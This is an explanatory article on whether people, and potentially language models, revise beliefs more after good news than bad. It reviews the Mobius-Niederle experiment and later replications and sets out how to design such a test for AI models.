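# Asymmetric updating on good and bad news in language models

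## What the test measures and the experiment it comes from

Asymmetric updating is the tendency to revise a belief more after good news than after bad news of the same reliability, or the reverse. Experimental economists study it mostly in people's beliefs about themselves, such as how clever they are or how well they did on a test. A person takes a test, estimates the chance that they did well, receives a message about the result that is only sometimes right, and then estimates the chance again. Because the experimenter knows how often such messages are right, they can work out the correct revision and check whether the person's was larger or smaller.

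A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can go through the same steps. It can answer test questions, estimate the probability that it did well, receive a message about its score and give a new probability. The test measures whether a message that it did well moves its estimate further than an equally reliable message that it did badly. If so, balanced feedback would still raise the model's estimate of its own ability, and a user who asks how far to trust its answers may get an inflated figure. No published study appears to have run the full procedure on a model's beliefs about its own ability. An experiment on students gave the procedure a form that many later researchers adopted.

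### Bayes' rule in log odds

The message in such an experiment, called a signal, is a statement about performance that is correct with a stated probability, here 75%. Good news is a signal that the test taker did well, and bad news is a signal that they did badly, whatever they believed beforehand. The prior is their estimate, before the signal, of the probability that they did well, and the posterior is their estimate after it.

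Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, determines what the posterior should be. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of having done well divided by the probability of not having done so. Good news is three times as likely for people who did well (75%) as for those who did not (25%), so it multiplies the odds by three. Bad news divides them by three. For example, a prior of 60% is odds of 1.5. Good news raises the odds to 4.5, a probability of about 82%, and bad news lowers them to 0.5, a probability of about 33%.

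The two moves are unequal in percentage points, 22 up and 27 down, so somebody who follows Bayes' rule perfectly from a prior of 60% looks like a pessimist if you compare percentages. From a prior of 40%, the same person looks like an optimist, rising 27 points or falling 22. Researchers therefore work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, multiplying the odds by three adds ln 3, about 1.10, and dividing them by three subtracts the same amount, whatever the prior. A prior of 60% is 0.41 in log odds, and good news takes it to 1.50 and bad news to −0.69.

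Responsiveness is the change in someone's belief divided by the change Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a person who thinks an outcome is 60% likely would move to 70% after good news and to 50% after bad news. Both moves are 10 percentage points, but the person is slightly more responsive to the good news (0.40) than to the bad (0.37).

The steps are equal only because the signal is right 75% of the time both for people who did well and for people who did badly. If the signal instead gave good news to 90% of those who did well and 50% of those who did badly, good news would be weak evidence (a step of 0.59) and bad news would be strong evidence (a step of 1.61). A rational person should then move nearly three times as far on bad news as on good news. "Equally reliable" therefore has to mean that the signal errs equally often in both directions.

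### Why overconfidence does not settle the matter

An older and much simpler way to look for this bias is to ask people how good they are and see whether too many claim to be above average. They usually do, at least for easy tasks. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) cites Svenson's 1981 finding that 88% of US drivers consider themselves safer than the median driver. One possible explanation is that drivers remember their good days and explain away their bad ones.

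Most people can believe they are better than average without making a mistake. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give an example with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and zero. Nobody knows their own type at first. Everyone drives for one period, and three fifths of them don't cause an accident. By Bayes' rule, each of these drivers has a 5/9 chance of being high-skilled, a 1/3 chance of being medium-skilled and a 1/9 chance of being low-skilled. So 60% of the drivers now think, with good reason, that they are probably in the top third.

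Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that better-than-average data can never show overconfidence by themselves. By their theorem, if a fraction y of people each believe they have at least a chance q of being in the top x of the population, rational updating can produce those beliefs exactly when q × y is no greater than x. For example, nine people in ten could each put their chance of being in the top half at 55% and all be reasoning correctly, since 0.9 × 0.55 is just under 0.5. If seven people in ten each saw an even chance of being in the top 30%, the product would be 0.35, and somebody would have to be wrong. Even then, the data would not be enough to tell whether the error came from how people handled evidence or from a belief they already held.

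Mobius and colleagues point out a similar problem in psychologists' studies of how people explain their successes and failures. In one standard design, people teach a student and then explain the student's results. They take credit when the student does well and blame the student's lack of effort when the student does badly. A teacher who was sure of their own skill from the start, and who thinks good teaching only works on students who try, would give the same seemingly self-serving explanations without having revised any belief.

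In all these cases the researcher has to guess what evidence the person had and how reliable they took it to be. The signal experiment removes the guesswork, because the researcher asks for the person's prior, which already includes whatever they knew about themselves, and states how accurate the new evidence is. A person can pass or fail this test whether they are overconfident or modest. Similarly, a language model that puts 80% on having beaten most other test takers may be overconfident, or it may be good at the test. To tell whether it updates evenly, we have to see how it responds to a signal of known accuracy.

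One loose end remains, which is that people may not believe the stated accuracy. It matters for reading the results below.

### The experiment

Mobius and colleagues ran their study online in April 2005 at a large private university, recruiting 1,058 undergraduates through a link on Facebook. The students had four minutes to answer as many of 30 logic questions as they could. One question asked which number is related to 6323 as DEVIL is related to LIVED (the answer is 3236, the digits in reverse). A student's score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and each point paid 25 cents.

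The researchers randomly assigned students one of nine versions of the quiz. A student's reference group, the people their score was compared with, was everyone who took the same version. The average score on the easiest version was about five times that on the hardest. Students who took a hard version were afterwards less confident of being in the top half, even though everyone in their reference group had faced the same questions.

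Throughout the experiment, students reported their probability of scoring in the top half of the reference group. Because this is a yes-or-no event, a single number describes the whole belief. Students gave that number before the quiz and again after it, under a payment rule that made an honest answer the most profitable. In each of the four rounds that followed, the student received a signal, "Top" or "Bottom", and gave a new probability, which served as the prior for the next round.

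To explain the signals' 75% accuracy to participants sitting alone at a computer, the researchers invented two robots: Wise Bob, who always reported the truth, and Joke Bob, who reported "Top" or "Bottom" at random. Each was equally likely to deliver a message, so on average half the messages came from Wise Bob and were right, and half of the rest were right by chance. The four signals were independent.

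Afterwards, the students could bid to learn exactly how they had done. About 9% put a negative value on this information, meaning they would have paid not to find out. As a control, a smaller group came back a month later for the same rounds of signals, this time about a robot's score.

After any given signal, about 36% of students reported the same probability as before. In the first round, 13% moved the wrong way, becoming less confident after good news or more confident after bad, though this fell to 7% by the fourth. For the main analysis, the researchers dropped everyone who ever moved the wrong way or never moved at all, which left 656 students. Some exclusion is reasonable with anonymous online participants, but this rule selects people by the behaviour under study, so it is worth checking whether the results change when the others are included.

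### The updating equation and its estimates

The statistical model is Bayes' rule in log odds with three adjustable weights. Write L for log odds, let G be 1 after good news and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 after bad news and 0 otherwise. Then:

L(posterior) = δ · L(prior) + β_H · G · ln 3 − β_L · B · ln 3 + error

The weight δ is persistence, the share of the prior that carries over into the posterior. β_H is responsiveness to good news and β_L is responsiveness to bad news. Under Bayes' rule all three equal 1. If both β_H and β_L are below 1, the person is conservative, which in this literature means updating too little on both good and bad news. If they differ, the person is asymmetric, and the asymmetry is positive when β_H is larger. The two faults are separate, so a person can be very conservative but respond equally to good and bad news, or can overreact to both but more strongly to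 good news.

Log odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, so the main estimates use only the 612 students who never reported either value. Each student completed four rounds, for a total of 2,448 revisions.

| Estimate | δ | β_H | β_L | p-value for β_H = β_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.814 | 0.374 | 0.295 | 0.009 |
| Round 2 | 0.925 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.408 |
| Round 3 | 0.942 | 0.334 | 0.303 | 0.305 |
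| Round 4 | 0.987 | 0.438 | 0.347 | 0.017 |
| All rounds | 0.924 | 0.370 | 0.302 | below 0.001 |
| All rounds, excluded students put back | 0.888 | 0.264 | 0.211 | below 0.001 |
| All rounds, instrumental variables | 0.963 | 0.371 | 0.294 | 0.001 |

The largest effect in the table by far is conservatism, meaning that students revised their beliefs about a third as much as Bayes' rule requires. A student at 50% should move to 75% after good news or 25% after bad news, but in the pooled estimates the average student moves to 60% or 42%.

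The asymmetry is real but much smaller, a gap of 0.07 between two coefficients that are both far below 1. Good news counted for about 23% more than bad. The text of the working paper puts the combined effect of one good and one bad signal at 26% of the effect of a good one alone, but the pooled coefficients give 18%, which is safer to quote. In the second and third rounds, taken separately, the gap is too small to distinguish from zero even with 612 people, which matters for anyone planning a similar test. The asymmetry is also easy to miss when changes are measured in percentage points. For a student starting at 60%, the same pooled estimates imply a rise of 8.6 points after good news and a fall of 8.9 after bad, which looks like no asymmetry.

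Putting the excluded students back lowers both coefficients, as one would expect when many of them ignored or misread the signals. Their ratio hardly changes. So the exclusions make the students look more responsive than they were but don't seem to have created the asymmetry.

Persistence, δ, is hard to estimate because students report their prior in each round with some error, which biases the estimate downward. Differences between people in how strongly they react can bias it upward. Mobius and colleagues addressed this by using the nine quiz versions. Students received a version at random, and harder versions lowered their confidence, so the version's difficulty can stand in for the prior without including the student's reporting errors. In the instrumental-variables row, which uses this method, δ is 0.963, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the pooled β_H and β_L are almost unchanged.

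Students' conservatism may be nothing more than distrust of the signal's stated accuracy. If they heard "75%" but privately treated it as 60%, because they were used to weaker evidence in daily life, their responsiveness would be 0.37 for good and bad news alike, which is the figure the researchers found for good news. The estimate for bad news corresponds to treating the signal as right about 58% of the time, so distrust can explain the asymmetry only if students distrusted bad news more than good. The researchers also report that students who scored in the top half on the quiz were as conservative and as asymmetric as those in the bottom half, which counts somewhat against confusion as the explanation.

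### The students who should have ended where they began

A second piece of evidence doesn't use the regression. By chance, 224 students received two good signals and two bad ones. These cancel exactly, so by Bayes' rule the students' final beliefs should equal their initial ones. Instead, their estimates rose by 4.8 percentage points on average (p < 0.001).

This is probably the most persuasive number in the study, and it is easy to explain. The 224 people seem to come from everyone who finished the experiment, including those the main analysis leaves out. A student in either half has a 21% chance of drawing two of each, which would give about 223 people out of the 1,058 who finished but only about 138 out of the 656 in the main analysis. The rise is also about the right size for the larger group. From a starting belief of 50%, the full-sample coefficients predict a rise of about 3 points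 by ordinary regression and about 5 by instrumental variables.

The other complication is persistence. If δ is below 1, beliefs move slightly towards 50% in every round, whatever the news. At the full-sample value of 0.888, a student who began at 40% would rise to about 44% over four rounds even with no asymmetry, and one who began at 60% would fall to about 56%. A group that started below 50% could show a rise for this reason alone. This is unlikely to be the main reason here, because the instrumental-variables estimates of δ are close to 1. But the comparison is cleanest when priors average about 50%, and a repeat of the experiment could be designed that way.

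### The published version

Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) published the journal version eleven years later, under the same title, in *Management Science*. The abstract keeps the main findings that people overweight positive feedback relative to negative, that they update too little overall, and that both biases are much weaker in a control experiment where no ego is at stake. It adds that shifting people's beliefs changed whether they chose to enter a competition, about equally for more and less biased people.

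The figures 0.924, 0.370 and 0.302 come from the 2011 working paper. The journal abstract of *Managing Self-Confidence* gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the estimates changed over eleven years of revision. A comparison with a language model's results should therefore use human values taken from the journal's tables or recomputed from its public data files.

### What carries over to a language model

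Bayes' rule applies to any source of probabilities, so the benchmark works for models too, and δ, β_H and β_L mean the same thing for a model as for a student. There is also some reason to think that models follow the rule closely enough for departures from it to be informative. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) put models in a courtroom game with three rounds of decisions on whether to convict. The models approximated Bayesian updating well by default, but all of them deviated from it in predictable ways, even when explicitly told to follow Bayes' rule.

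So a model's β_H may well differ from its β_L for reasons that have nothing to do with itself. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models give more weight to evidence that a patient is getting worse than to matched evidence that the patient is improving, even though the evidence is only about the patient. This makes the control condition, the same problem with the same numbers about something other than the model's own ability, even more necessary for models than it was for students.

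Students in the experiment stood to lose money if they misreported a belief, which is a large part of why economists take their reports seriously. A language model has no earnings to lose, so it lacks this incentive. When a model writes that it has a 60% chance of being in the top half, researchers need to check separately whether that figure fits the rest of its behaviour.

The usual explanation of the human result, and the one preferred in the original study, is that people like to think well of themselves. Nothing obvious in a language model corresponds to this, and it isn't clear that a question about "your" score elicits anything specific to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour on test items. The predictions fell short of the measured rates by 0.19 on average, and the average of other models' self-reports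 predicted a given model's behaviour slightly better than its own self-report did (mean error 0.23 against 0.25). A model's stated prior about itself may therefore be mostly a prior about AI systems in general.

Still, "no evident self-esteem" describes particular models as their developers release them, and training can change it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about themselves, for instance about their own worth. Copies of a Llama 3.1 model with the negative belief about worth changed their answers after pushback 19 to 23 percentage points more often than copies with the positive one. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two other small models, the gap was only about 1 point. So an instilled belief about itself can change how a model reacts to criticism, at least in some models. Reacting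 to criticism is similar enough to responding to bad news that nobody should assume in advance how such a model would respond to bad news.

Unlike a student, a model can be tested repeatedly from the same prior in the same context. Each student saw one sequence of four signals and could not unlearn it, so the estimates of β_H and β_L rest on comparing different people, or the same person at different moments. With a model, the experimenter can save the conversation after it has stated its prior, add good news and record the posterior, then return to the saved point and add bad news instead. Repeating this thousands of times across the whole range of priors makes it easy to detect a gap of 0.07, which was barely detectable in four rounds with 612 students. A thousand runs on one model estimate its coefficients on that test quite precisely, but they are still data from a single subject, so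 a researcher has to test many models to learn whether language models in general favour good news.

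## What the experiments on people found, and why they disagree

The students in the first experiment gave good news about 23% more weight than bad news. Similar experiments by other economists have had conflicting results. Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, counted eleven studies in economics. In three, people responded more strongly to good news, in three they responded more strongly to bad news, and in five there was no reliable difference.

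Researchers disagree even about how to classify the results. Barron lists a 2016 paper by Schwardmann and van der Weele among the five that found no asymmetry. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, report that the same paper, which van der Weele co-wrote, found a tendency to overweight bad news.

Psychologists are closer to a consensus that people favour good news. Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, and found that they revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Shah and colleagues (2016) argue that many such studies have faulty methods, and Garrett and Sharot (2017) reply that the effect survives the criticism. The 2011 study didn't pay people for accurate answers or give them signals whose accuracy was stated, so the economic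 experiments are a better comparison for a language model.

### Beliefs about one's own performance

Besides the original experiment, the best-known evidence for optimism comes from Eil and Rao's *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011). They asked people to estimate their rank in intelligence and attractiveness, choosing among ten ranks instead of two halves. People responded more to good news than to bad, but not in a control task about a neutral number. Barron notes that the asymmetry held for attractiveness but not for intelligence, although other papers cite the study as evidence for both. This matters for testing a model because a question-answering test is much more like an intelligence test than a rating of attractiveness.

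By contrast, Ertaç (2011), in *Does self-relevance affect information processing?*, found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance than to good. Participants solved two theoretically equivalent problems, one with feedback on their own performance and the other purely statistical. There were three possible results, and participants learned for certain from a signal whether one of them was true, for instance whether they were at the top.

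Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, asked about absolute scores to test whether the bias depends on comparing oneself with others. About 130 people took a ten-question quiz. Half estimated their own score and half a stranger's, giving a probability for every score from 0 to 10. Each person then received a number equal to the true score plus an error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely.

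Under Bayes' rule, the number rules out every score more than two points away from it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Someone who thinks six and seven are equally likely and then receives a five has had a disappointing message but shouldn't change their mind, since both scores are still possible.

People overestimated their own scores but not other people's, and they tended to believe that bad luck had lowered the number they received as feedback. The working paper attributes this to overconfidence before the feedback. Beliefs moved slightly more than Bayes' rule requires, and for most people they moved about equally in both directions. A few participants whose initial beliefs were far off accounted for most of the small asymmetry. In the journal version, *An unlucky feeling*, Grossman and Owens (2012) report that people thought the feedback understated their score by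 13%. They still attribute this largely to overconfident priors, and less to biased updating.

Buser and colleagues repeated the original experiment much more closely. They had 297 students at Aarhus University do three tasks: pattern puzzles, anagrams, and finding two numbers in a grid that add up to 10. After each task, students estimated their chance of being in the top half of a group of eight and received six signals, each correct 70% of the time. When the analysis excluded only tasks where a student reported 0% or 100%, β_H was 0.358 and β_L was 0.254, a larger gap than in the original study. When it also excluded every task on which a student had ever revised in the wrong direction, the estimates were 0.404 and 0.398. That difference was not significant (p = 0.759), and the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to rule out the original gap of 0.07.

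The researchers also used the three tasks to check whether asymmetry is a stable trait. They compared each student's revisions with the average for others who had the same prior and signal. Students who revised their beliefs unusually little on one task tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. For asymmetry, the correlations were only −0.04, 0.10 and 0.15. Students were also more confident and more conservative on tasks they considered relevant to their field of study, but no more asymmetric. If people favour good news to protect their self-image, the asymmetry should have been larger on those tasks.

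Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, looked for the bias one step earlier, in how people judge where their signals come from. Online participants took an intelligence test and then saw two signals about whether they had scored in the top half, each correct two thirds of the time. Half the time, the second signal was a copy of the first. Two matching good signals have a probability of 5/9 for someone in the top half and 2/9 for anyone else, so they should multiply the odds of being in the top half by 2.5, not by 4 as two independent signals would.

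Among the 444 people who saw matching signals, those who saw two good signals rated the chance that the second signal was new about 4 percentage points higher than those who saw two bad ones, after adjustment for what Bayes' rule implies (p = 0.036). The difference disappeared in a control group who received signals about a random draw of balls. The difference in the main group didn't carry over into beliefs about ability, where responsiveness was 0.641 to good news and 0.621 to bad (p = 0.802). This null result is much weaker evidence than the one from Aarhus, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so a gap of 0.07 could easily have gone undetected.

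### Events that are nobody's achievement

An asymmetry in beliefs about oneself is evidence of a self-serving bias only if it is missing from beliefs about other things. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, tested this with 326 participants at New York University and four events. One was scoring in the top 15% on a maths and verbal quiz, and another was having guessed the average temperature on a past day to within 5 degrees Fahrenheit. The other two were outcomes of dice rolls. About three in ten participants answered the quiz question about somebody else's score. Each event had an even chance of carrying an $80 prize, which gave people a reason to hope for the event. Participants then received three signals, each correct two thirds of the time.

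People gave bad news far more weight than good news about their own quiz results, but weighted the two almost equally for a stranger's results. Dice rolls, which don't reflect on anyone, produced even larger gaps in the same direction, so the quiz results aren't enough to show that people are hard on themselves. Across all events in which people had a personal or financial stake, bad news outweighed good by 0.189. When they had no stake, a signal that the event hadn't happened outweighed a signal that it had by 0.236. These two gaps didn't differ significantly (p = 0.55), and the $80 prize made no difference.

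In Barron's own experiment, the news had no bearing on how people saw themselves. In London and Berlin, 222 people watched a computer draw balls from one of two urns, each with five balls of one colour and three of the other. They knew the prior probability of each urn, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6, and gave a new estimate after each of five draws. Some stood to win £10 if the balls came from the first urn and 10p if they came from the second, while a control group got 10p either way. On average, people updated almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, with no reliable asymmetry in any group.

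Barron also checked this without a regression, by comparing answers from mirror-image situations. Someone with a prior of 1/6 who sees a ball favouring the first urn is in the opposite position to someone with a prior of 5/6 who sees a ball against it. If people treat good and bad news alike, their answers should mirror each other. None of the 45 comparisons within and between the groups was significant at the 5% level.

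The table collects the estimates that use the same updating equation. For neutral events, "good" means a signal that the event happened.

| Study | Event | β_H (good) | β_L (bad) | p-value for β_H = β_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buser and colleagues | Own rank, wrong-way moves kept | 0.358 | 0.254 | below 0.001 |
| Buser and colleagues | Own rank, wrong-way moves excluded | 0.404 | 0.398 | 0.759 |
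| Bolte and Fan | Own rank, two matching signals | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.802 |
| Coutts | Own quiz result | 0.590 | 0.834 | below 0.001 |
| Coutts | Another person's quiz result | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.894 |
| Coutts | Temperature guess | 0.684 | 0.818 | 0.066 |
| Coutts | Two dice | 0.476 | 0.821 | 0.040 |
| Coutts | Four dice | 0.404 | 0.886 | below 0.001 |
| Barron | Urn with £10 prize, payments shown combined | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
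| Barron | Urn with £10 prize, payments shown separately | 1.14 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Barron | Urn with equal payments | 1.09 | 1.16 | 0.31 |

The urn estimates are imprecise. The standard errors for the difference between the two prize groups' coefficients are roughly 0.09, so a gap of 0.07 can't be ruled out. But the coefficients are near 1, so if good news counted for 23% more, the gap would be about 0.2, which would more likely than not have been detected.

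### Differences in design

Differences in the number of possible outcomes don't fully explain why the results disagree. Eil and Rao used ten ranks, Ertaç three results, and Grossman and Owens eleven scores, but Barron points out that experiments with just two outcomes and two kinds of signal have also variously found optimism, pessimism and no asymmetry. Grossman and Owens suggest that comparison with other people triggers the bias, but the Aarhus students compared themselves with others and showed no asymmetry once updates in the wrong direction were removed.

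People's priors could matter more. Buser and colleagues found that students moved by roughly the same number of percentage points wherever they started, although Bayes' rule calls for smaller moves near 0% and 100%. Suppose someone always moves 10 points. From 20% they go up to 30% or down to 10%, which in log odds is a rise of 0.54 or a fall of 0.81. With signals that are 75% accurate, that gives a β_H of 0.49 and a β_L of 0.74, so the person looks like a pessimist. From 80% the two figures swap, and the person looks like an optimist. The average prior in Coutts's experiment was 36%, so fixed steps could have produced the pessimism there. But if they were the cause, the asymmetry should have reversed among people whose priors were above 50%, and it didn't.

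After seeing the data, Coutts proposed a different explanation, that people seem to discount whichever kind of signal is in the minority. The events were unlikely, so 63% of the signals were bad. In the final round, people who had received one good signal out of three gave good signals a weight (β_H) of 0.305 and bad signals a weight (β_L) of 0.967. For people who had received two good signals out of three, the weights were 0.863 and 0.557.

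The order of signals also mattered. After a bad signal and then a good one, people gave bad news 0.317 more weight than good news in the third round. After a good signal and then a bad one, the difference was only 0.006. Under Bayes' rule, neither the mix nor the order of earlier signals should affect the response to a new one.

This may well explain the pessimism in Coutts's data, and perhaps in Ertaç's, where good signals were also rarer. It doesn't explain why the original experiment found optimism while the Aarhus students who updated in the right direction showed no asymmetry, since signals were balanced on average in both.

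Results can also be distorted because people who did well get more good news, so any difference in how strong and weak performers update can look like an asymmetry. Barron imagines a group in which the strong performers follow Bayes' rule and the weak ones ignore all signals. If the two types are equally common and signals are 75% accurate, three quarters of the good news but only a quarter of the bad news goes to people who respond to it. The group's average responsiveness would be 0.75 to good news and 0.25 to bad, although nobody in it treats the two differently. The original study found no difference in updating between its top and bottom halves, and Coutts found only weak signs of one. The problem can't arise in Barron's own experiment, because chance decides which urn is the right one.

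Barron also gave people their priors, whereas most of the other experiments asked people to form their own. Gotthard-Real (2017) also supplied the priors and found no asymmetry either, so a stated prior may be enough to prevent the bias. Someone judging their own ability may have only a vague idea, such as "somewhere between 50% and 70%", which leaves more room for wishful thinking. But experiments in which people formed their own priors gave mixed results, so vagueness alone doesn't predict the direction of the asymmetry.

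Including or excluding people who move the wrong way changes the result in at least one study. The original experiment found the asymmetry either way, but the Aarhus experiment found it only when they were included. About 10% of revisions in Aarhus went the wrong way, and these were roughly twice as common after bad news, so some students became more confident on hearing that they had probably done badly. Carelessness alone should be equally common after good and bad news, so Buser and colleagues suspect a self-serving motive. But the same students were also more likely to ignore good news than bad, by about 6 percentage points, which doesn't look self-serving. Excluding the tasks with wrong-way moves also cuts the data by more than half, from 4,507 revisions to 2,197.

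The experiments also differ in how they pay people for honest answers. Some used a quadratic scoring rule, which pays less the further the stated probability is from the truth. This rule gives cautious people a reason to shade their answers towards 50%, and if they also stand to win a prize when the event happens, they can hedge by reporting a lower probability for it. Barron showed two groups the same payments in different layouts, and the group whose layout made the hedge easier to see reported lower probabilities. Yet the estimates of β_H and β_L barely changed, probably because hedging lowers both the prior and the posterior.

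The original experiment and those by Coutts, Buser and colleagues, and Bolte and Fan all used another payment rule, in which people state what chance of winning a lottery would be as good as a bet on the event. Their results are as mixed as those of the other experiments, so the payment rule can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

A more promising explanation for the disagreement is that the experiments differed in whether participants expected to learn the truth. Bolte and Fan cite Drobner (2022), who found a stronger asymmetry when participants didn't expect to learn their real result at the end. It makes sense that flattering beliefs are easier to keep when people don't expect them to be corrected. Bolte and Fan didn't tell their participants whether they would learn the result, and they think this may have weakened the effect in their data.

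### What a model that imitates people would do

The experiments on people disagree, so they give no basis for predicting which asymmetry, if any, a language model would pick up from text that people wrote. A model that favoured good news would resemble the original students, one that favoured bad news would resemble Coutts's participants, and one that treated both alike would resemble the participants in the five studies where Barron counts no reliable difference. Any of these results could be called human-like, so none is good evidence that a model is imitating people.

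A model might also imitate what people have written about the bias. The common view in psychology is that people give more weight to good news than to bad, so the model's training text probably includes more statements of that view than reports of experiments that found no such bias. If so, a model asked to answer as a typical person might show more optimism than typical people do in these experiments.

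Conservatism, or updating too little, is a somewhat safer prediction. People updated too little about their own performance in the original experiment and in those of Coutts, Buser and colleagues, and Bolte and Fan. But Grossman and Owens found a slight overreaction, and Barron's participants, who had stated priors and nothing personal at stake, updated nearly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Individual answers may be a better sign than average coefficients of whether a model is imitating people. After a signal, 36% of answers didn't change in the original experiment, 41% in Coutts's and about 25% in the Aarhus experiment. In Coutts's data, these unchanged answers account for all of the conservatism. In all three experiments, between 5% and 13% of revisions went the wrong way. A model that revises its answer slightly in the right direction after every signal could match the students' average β_H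 and β_L while behaving unlike any group of students.

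## Choosing the ability and eliciting the prior

The students in the original experiment judged whether they had scored in the top half of the people who took the same version of the quiz. A language model needs a similar claim to judge, such as "your score on this quiz is in the top half of these 20 models". It should be a yes-or-no claim, so that a single probability is enough to express the model's belief. The experimenter has to know whether the claim is true in order to produce signals that are right 75% of the time. The model has to be unsure, because it would learn little from a signal if it already knew the answer.

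### Questions the model hasn't seen

Published test questions are a poor choice because the web text models learn from may contain the questions, the answers and articles about which models do best on them. A model that has learned a published ranking can state its rank without assessing its own ability.

Programs can generate new questions instead. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) produced 100 mathematics and logic questions this way, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and short programs that checked the answers. Random numbers in the questions made it unlikely that the exact wording was in any model's training data. Todasco also excluded OpenAI's models from the study because one of them had written the questions. The same precaution makes sense when choosing a reference group.

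Questions about the future are another option, since nobody can have read the answers. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on the tournament's 104 matches. But the experimenter can't produce a signal until the matches are over, and the leading models made much the same predictions. When models predict alike, their ranking depends largely on luck, so a claim about a model's rank conveys little about its ability.

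The model shouldn't be able to search for the answer during the session either. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), a study of how models revise probabilities about everyday scenes, Jhang instructed models in the prompts not to use tools. Where the software kept logs, Jhang discarded any attempt in which a model had used a tool.

### The reference group

The reference group should consist of real test takers who answered the same questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) instead asked models to play an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person, then compared their confidence in each role with their confidence as themselves. This shows how a model portrays other people's confidence, but these roles have no real scores to compare with the model's, so the experimenter has no true ranking on which to base the signals.

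If the prompt names the other models, the prior may just reflect their reputations, and the model may have no information about those released after its training. Todasco described each model's capabilities briefly and left out the brand names, which seems a good compromise. Reputation can also mislead. DeepSeek R1, which Todasco had classed as an older model, answered 97 of the 100 questions correctly, more than any of the three newer models.

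A fixed score, such as "at least 12 of 20 right", is easy to adjust and avoids having to describe rivals. But it departs from the original experiment, in which students compared themselves with others. It isn't clear from the human evidence how much that matters.

Whichever claim the experimenter chooses, the experiment needs many quizzes, with the claim true on about half of them. With only one quiz, a model that is in the top half will get good news three quarters of the time, and in Coutts's data people seemed to discount whichever kind of news was rarer.

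### Setting the difficulty

Priors should fall between about 20% and 80%, and ideally near 50%. Closer to 0% or 100%, a few percentage points make a large difference in log odds, and models tend not to report such fine differences. Jhang cites earlier research showing that their stated confidence is mostly a multiple of five. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule perfectly but rounds each posterior to the nearest 5%. With signals that are 75% accurate, its responsiveness would look like this:

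| Prior | β_H (good news) | β_L (bad news) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 95% | no finite value | 1.10 |

Below 50% the two columns swap. At a prior of 80%, rounding alone makes the model look pessimistic, with a gap five times as large as the students' gap, which runs in the other direction. The distortion cancels out only if the priors lie evenly on both sides of 50%.

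Asking harder questions may not lower a model's high prior. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models how confident they were in their answers, from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. On the 842 test questions for which the researchers could compare all their measures, the models were right only 28% of the time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same ceiling effect in other small models, which report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

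A stricter claim, such as "top quarter" instead of "top half", may work where harder questions don't. The experimenter should pick the claims in pilot runs and then measure the priors again. Stated priors contain random error, so a model that gives a claim 50% in the pilot may well give it 55% the next time. If the experimenter used the pilot figure as the prior, this difference would look like updating.

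### This conversation or the model in general

A claim can be about the answers the model has just given or about how well it does on such quizzes in general. The first kind is closer to what the students judged. But the questions and answers are still in the model's context, so a model that reasons before replying can solve the problems again and change its estimate for reasons unrelated to the signal. Asking for the estimate a second time without any signal would show how often this happens.

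The score also has to come from the same conversation. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, asked models the same questions in a plain test and again inside a game. Some answers changed from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right, so a model could be in the top half in one session and the bottom half in the next.

When a claim is about general ability, the experimenter measures that ability over many runs, and the model has no particular answers to recheck. But the model also has less evidence to base its prior on, so the prior may mostly reflect beliefs about AI systems in general, as the results of *Strangers to Themselves* suggest.

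The choice also determines how to measure the prior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief about general ability should therefore be averaged over many fresh conversations. If the belief is instead about the model's score in one conversation, the prior has to be measured in that conversation and the posterior in a continuation of it.

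### Paying people for honest answers

Mobius and colleagues offered students two ways to win $3, either a bet that their own score was in the top half or a lottery that paid with probability x. Each student named the x that made the two equally attractive. The computer then drew a random number y between 0% and 100%. If y was higher than x, the student played a lottery with chance y of winning. Otherwise, they won if their score was in the top half.

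Suppose a student thinks they have a 60% chance of being in the top half. If they name 80% and the computer draws 70%, they keep their 60% chance when they could have had 70%. If they name 40% and the computer draws 50%, they get a 50% lottery instead of their 60% chance. Naming 60% avoids both mistakes and gives a 68% chance of winning overall, compared with 66% for naming either 40% or 80%.

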